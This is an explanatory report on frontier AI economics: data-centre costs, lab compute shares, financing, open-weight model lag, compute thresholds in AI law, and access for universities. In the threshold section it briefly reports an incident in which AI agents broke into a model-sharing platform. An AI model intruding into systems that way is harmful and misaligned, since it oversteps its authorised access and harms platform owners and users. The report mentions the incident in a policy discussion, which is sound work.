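Only a few companies can pay for the research, training and computing capacity behind the most capable AI models. Other developers match those models after about three to ten months, depending on the test. Customers can use a model nearly as good as the best for a fraction of the price.

### What a gigawatt costs

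The leading companies now plan their computing capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to the technology news outlet The Information.

The data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's cost model, which spreads the capital over the equipment's working life and adds the return that investors expect. Servers account for 60% of that cost, and electricity, at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, for only about $0.6 billion. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts just three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so the cost depends far more on how long chips stay useful than on the price of power.

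A gigawatt provides far more computing than one training run needs. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would use about 33,000 H100s for 100 days. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the run would need less than 4% of a gigawatt. Renting the chips would cost roughly $120 million to $240 million. At the three companies whose research budgets are known, total research computing cost about 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, which suggests a developer would need $0.5 billion to $2.4 billion for computing, plus salaries.

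A large company or a rich government could find that much money. It would also need researchers who can get as much out of 10^26 FLOP as Anthropic does. The leading developers need gigawatts of power because they train many models, run huge numbers of experiments and serve customers at the same time.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, the five leading laboratories used in December 2025. The last column compares these figures with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents probably operating worldwide.

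| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 4% |

The five laboratories together had about 38% of the world's AI computing capacity. The world total depends on how long companies take to install the chips they buy. A total as low as 12 million is plausible, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and would raise their share to about half. The remaining capacity runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

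OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A laboratory can therefore use a gigawatt of computing capacity without having $38 billion in cash, as long as it can convince somebody that it will pay the rent for years.

The leaders' share of the world's computing capacity is likely to grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20%, and their share rises by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching around 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Sustaining fourfold yearly growth would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

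### Can the money run out?

Anthropic's expansion shows how much lenders will provide. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Together, the TPU systems and data centres account for up to $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, which falls between Epoch AI's estimate and Huang's.

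A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPUs, will cover most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google supports the rent on the data centres in a similar way. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not back, partly because the lenders of that money are also last in line for repayment.

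Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because access to capital differs between companies. Lenders will finance a laboratory whose revenue is growing very fast and whose suppliers guarantee most of the debt, but a newcomer would have neither advantage.

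Even the largest companies are approaching the limit of what they can fund with cash from their operations. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed that cash by the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding.

### Is it bad to have so few developers?

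The only company offering a valuable ability can charge a great deal for it. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to have a temporary monopoly, or nearly one, whenever a new ability first appears. These investors might keep their customers even after rivals' models become equally good, either by building their models into products that customers find hard to leave or by using early profits to lower their costs.

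On the other hand, a small group of developers is easier to supervise and coordinate. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, to appear first in models from the companies that invest the most. A government that requires safety tests from those few companies can find such an ability before it spreads. As more developers become able to reproduce it, coordination gets harder and accidents and misuse become more likely.

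Both arguments could be right, because having few developers could make accidents easier to prevent and still give those developers too much economic power. The safety benefit also lasts only while the ability stays with the leaders, and it depends on governments or the companies using that time. Hundreds of developers would find it much harder to agree on the shared measures for pacing AI development that Kaplan offered to work on with OpenAI.

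### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

In Pilz and colleagues' model, more efficient training lets poorer developers reach an existing ability (the access effect) and gives every developer a better AI model for the same money (the performance effect). They describe three groups with fixed budgets. Large investors reach a new ability first, then medium-sized companies, and finally individuals or academics. By then, the large investors have moved on to something better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but in the meantime the leading developers had built GPT-3.

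If the leaders also raise their budgets, they pull further ahead. A simple formula gives the delay before a follower can afford to match a leader's model. Suppose the leader's budget is *R* times the follower's, both budgets grow by a factor of *g* a year, and the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of *f* a year. Then:

delay in years = ln *R* ÷ ln(*f* × *g*)

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that the cost of a given ability falls about eightfold a year, while the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At these rates, a follower whose budget stays at a tenth of the leader's is about nine months behind. If the follower's budget doesn't grow, its models still improve quickly, but the delay starts at 13 months and lengthens by about five months each year.

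Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for tasks with a ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further investment brought the leaders almost nothing and others could catch up. In competitive uses such as financial trading, by contrast, even a slightly better model can bring in most of the profit.

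### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag of open-weight models is the best available test of this argument, since anyone can download these models once they are released. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of today's best open one. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own index of abilities. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI both give estimates for cybersecurity, the latter as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

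| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Semafor, citing AISI | Cybersecurity, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
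| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Other flagship releases were between 71 days (Llama 3.1-405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at launch. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the strongest models in existence could be longer.

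Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can tune their models to published questions, which is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lag. If the private tests are the better guide, open-weight models are most of a year behind the frontier.

By the formula above, a lag of three to four months corresponds to a two- to threefold difference in budget, and a lag of eight to ten months to a seven- to twelvefold difference. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The longer lags are therefore roughly what we would expect from the difference in budgets, while the shorter ones suggest that followers have some way to make up for much of it.

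Epoch AI considers three ways that developers with less computing power might catch up with the leaders. They could invent better methods, but richer laboratories have more computing power for experiments and can pay researchers more. They could copy the leaders' methods, but this takes time, and the leaders can copy theirs too. The most promising way is distillation, which means training a model on the output of stronger ones. Epoch AI guesses that this makes training several times as efficient, enough to narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but probably not to close it. Distilled models may also do especially well on familiar benchmarks, which would fit the longer lag on private tests.

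For security, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare. That time seems to be getting shorter, since AISI had measured gaps of up to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. This has not yet visibly affected the public. In Epoch AI's polls, American adults were no more likely to report cyber incidents in September 2026 than in June.

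### Counting models above a threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses 10^26. Falling costs weaken a fixed threshold because more developers can afford to cross it and because developers can build capable models without crossing it.

Epoch AI and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) each forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models, then assumed that compute would be distributed among them much as it had been since 2010. Kumar and Manning started from the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divided that share between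 large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Epoch AI's ranges run from a scenario of disappointing progress to one of booming investment, while Kumar and Manning's are 90% intervals. The forecasts are not independent because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. Both forecasts imply very fast growth, since only two publicly available models were estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP in April 2025.

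Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a model dangerous enough to regulate one year could fall outside the rule the next without becoming any safer. GPT-6 Astra is the largest known run, so the threshold would now be just below 10^26 FLOP.

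### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

Sam McCandlish disclosed that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, according to IT之家. He said Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He also said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models, because they relied on the higher threshold alone. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient.

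Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, would help only temporarily. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, developers would need only 10^25 FLOP to match a 10^26 FLOP model after about 15 months. If the fall were threefold a year, reaching that point would take about 25 months. The lower threshold would also cover many developers far from the frontier, because a 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $12 million to $24 million at rental prices.

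Training compute has other weaknesses as a measure of ability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. A single total for both stages of training hides how much more the second stage contributed per operation. The total can also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, and it doesn't account for the tools a model can use once it is on sale. A limit based on how well a model predicts text would have a similar gap because, as Kaplan points out, that measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

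Regulators still have good reasons to use training compute as a measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, inspectors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. Epoch AI suggests using it to choose which models to examine more closely, and combining it with tests of their abilities or with rules for whole companies. McCandlish likewise wants rules to depend partly on a model's abilities and on how fast AI is speeding up research.

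The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN cites a plan that would let developers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. The chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 could have performed nearly 500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each taking 100 days. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would therefore miss many places where such a run could happen.

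### Who can use the best models

Using a frontier model costs far less than building one. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index by December, costs four times as much per token as Kimi.

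For many jobs, the cheaper model is good enough. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, costs fall enormously once an open model can do a task, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A firm that uses AI to sort invoices can therefore save a great deal by waiting a few months, while one competing to find a new drug may have to pay for the newest model because its rivals will.

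Shortages of computing capacity also limit access. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages in April 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that subscribers are affected most because someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but still pays the same $20 a month. Providers respond by limiting use or by sending requests to smaller models by default.

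How many people can use AI at once depends greatly on which model they use. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If demand for the best models exceeds that supply, providers will have to ration them by price or quota, while cheaper models could remain plentiful.

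Releasing a model's weights can ease a shortage of computing capacity at its developer, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity.

Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Others would then be unable to buy access at any price, and laboratories that are behind would find it harder to learn from those models.

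### Universities and smaller countries

Companies own most of the world's large AI computing systems and governments own far fewer, according to an Epoch AI study of 500 systems reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. A public computing centre would have to match both increases to keep pace.

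Suppose a government gives its universities $100 million of computing a year. At $2 an hour, that buys 50 million H100-hours, less than two-thirds of what one training run of 10^26 FLOP requires. If the universities divide their budget as the AI companies do, they will have about $10 million to $25 million for final training runs. That pays for roughly 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4 used in 2022. With today's methods and data, the model should be better than GPT-4 but well behind the frontier.

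Public projects are on this scale or smaller. The Swiss universities' Apertus-70B used about $12 million of computing, and AI Singapore's adaptation of a Meta model to South-East Asian languages used about $150,000. For a country that mainly wants AI to work well in its own languages, adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one, but the country then depends on what other developers choose to release.

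Universities can also study open-weight models that they could not afford to train. AISI points out that users can host such models privately, modify them and pay only for the computing. The largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, just storing them takes the memory of 38 H100s, which cost about $950,000. Almost any department can afford to run smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

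This access could shrink if developers stop releasing their best models openly. According to Epoch AI, Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with open weights.
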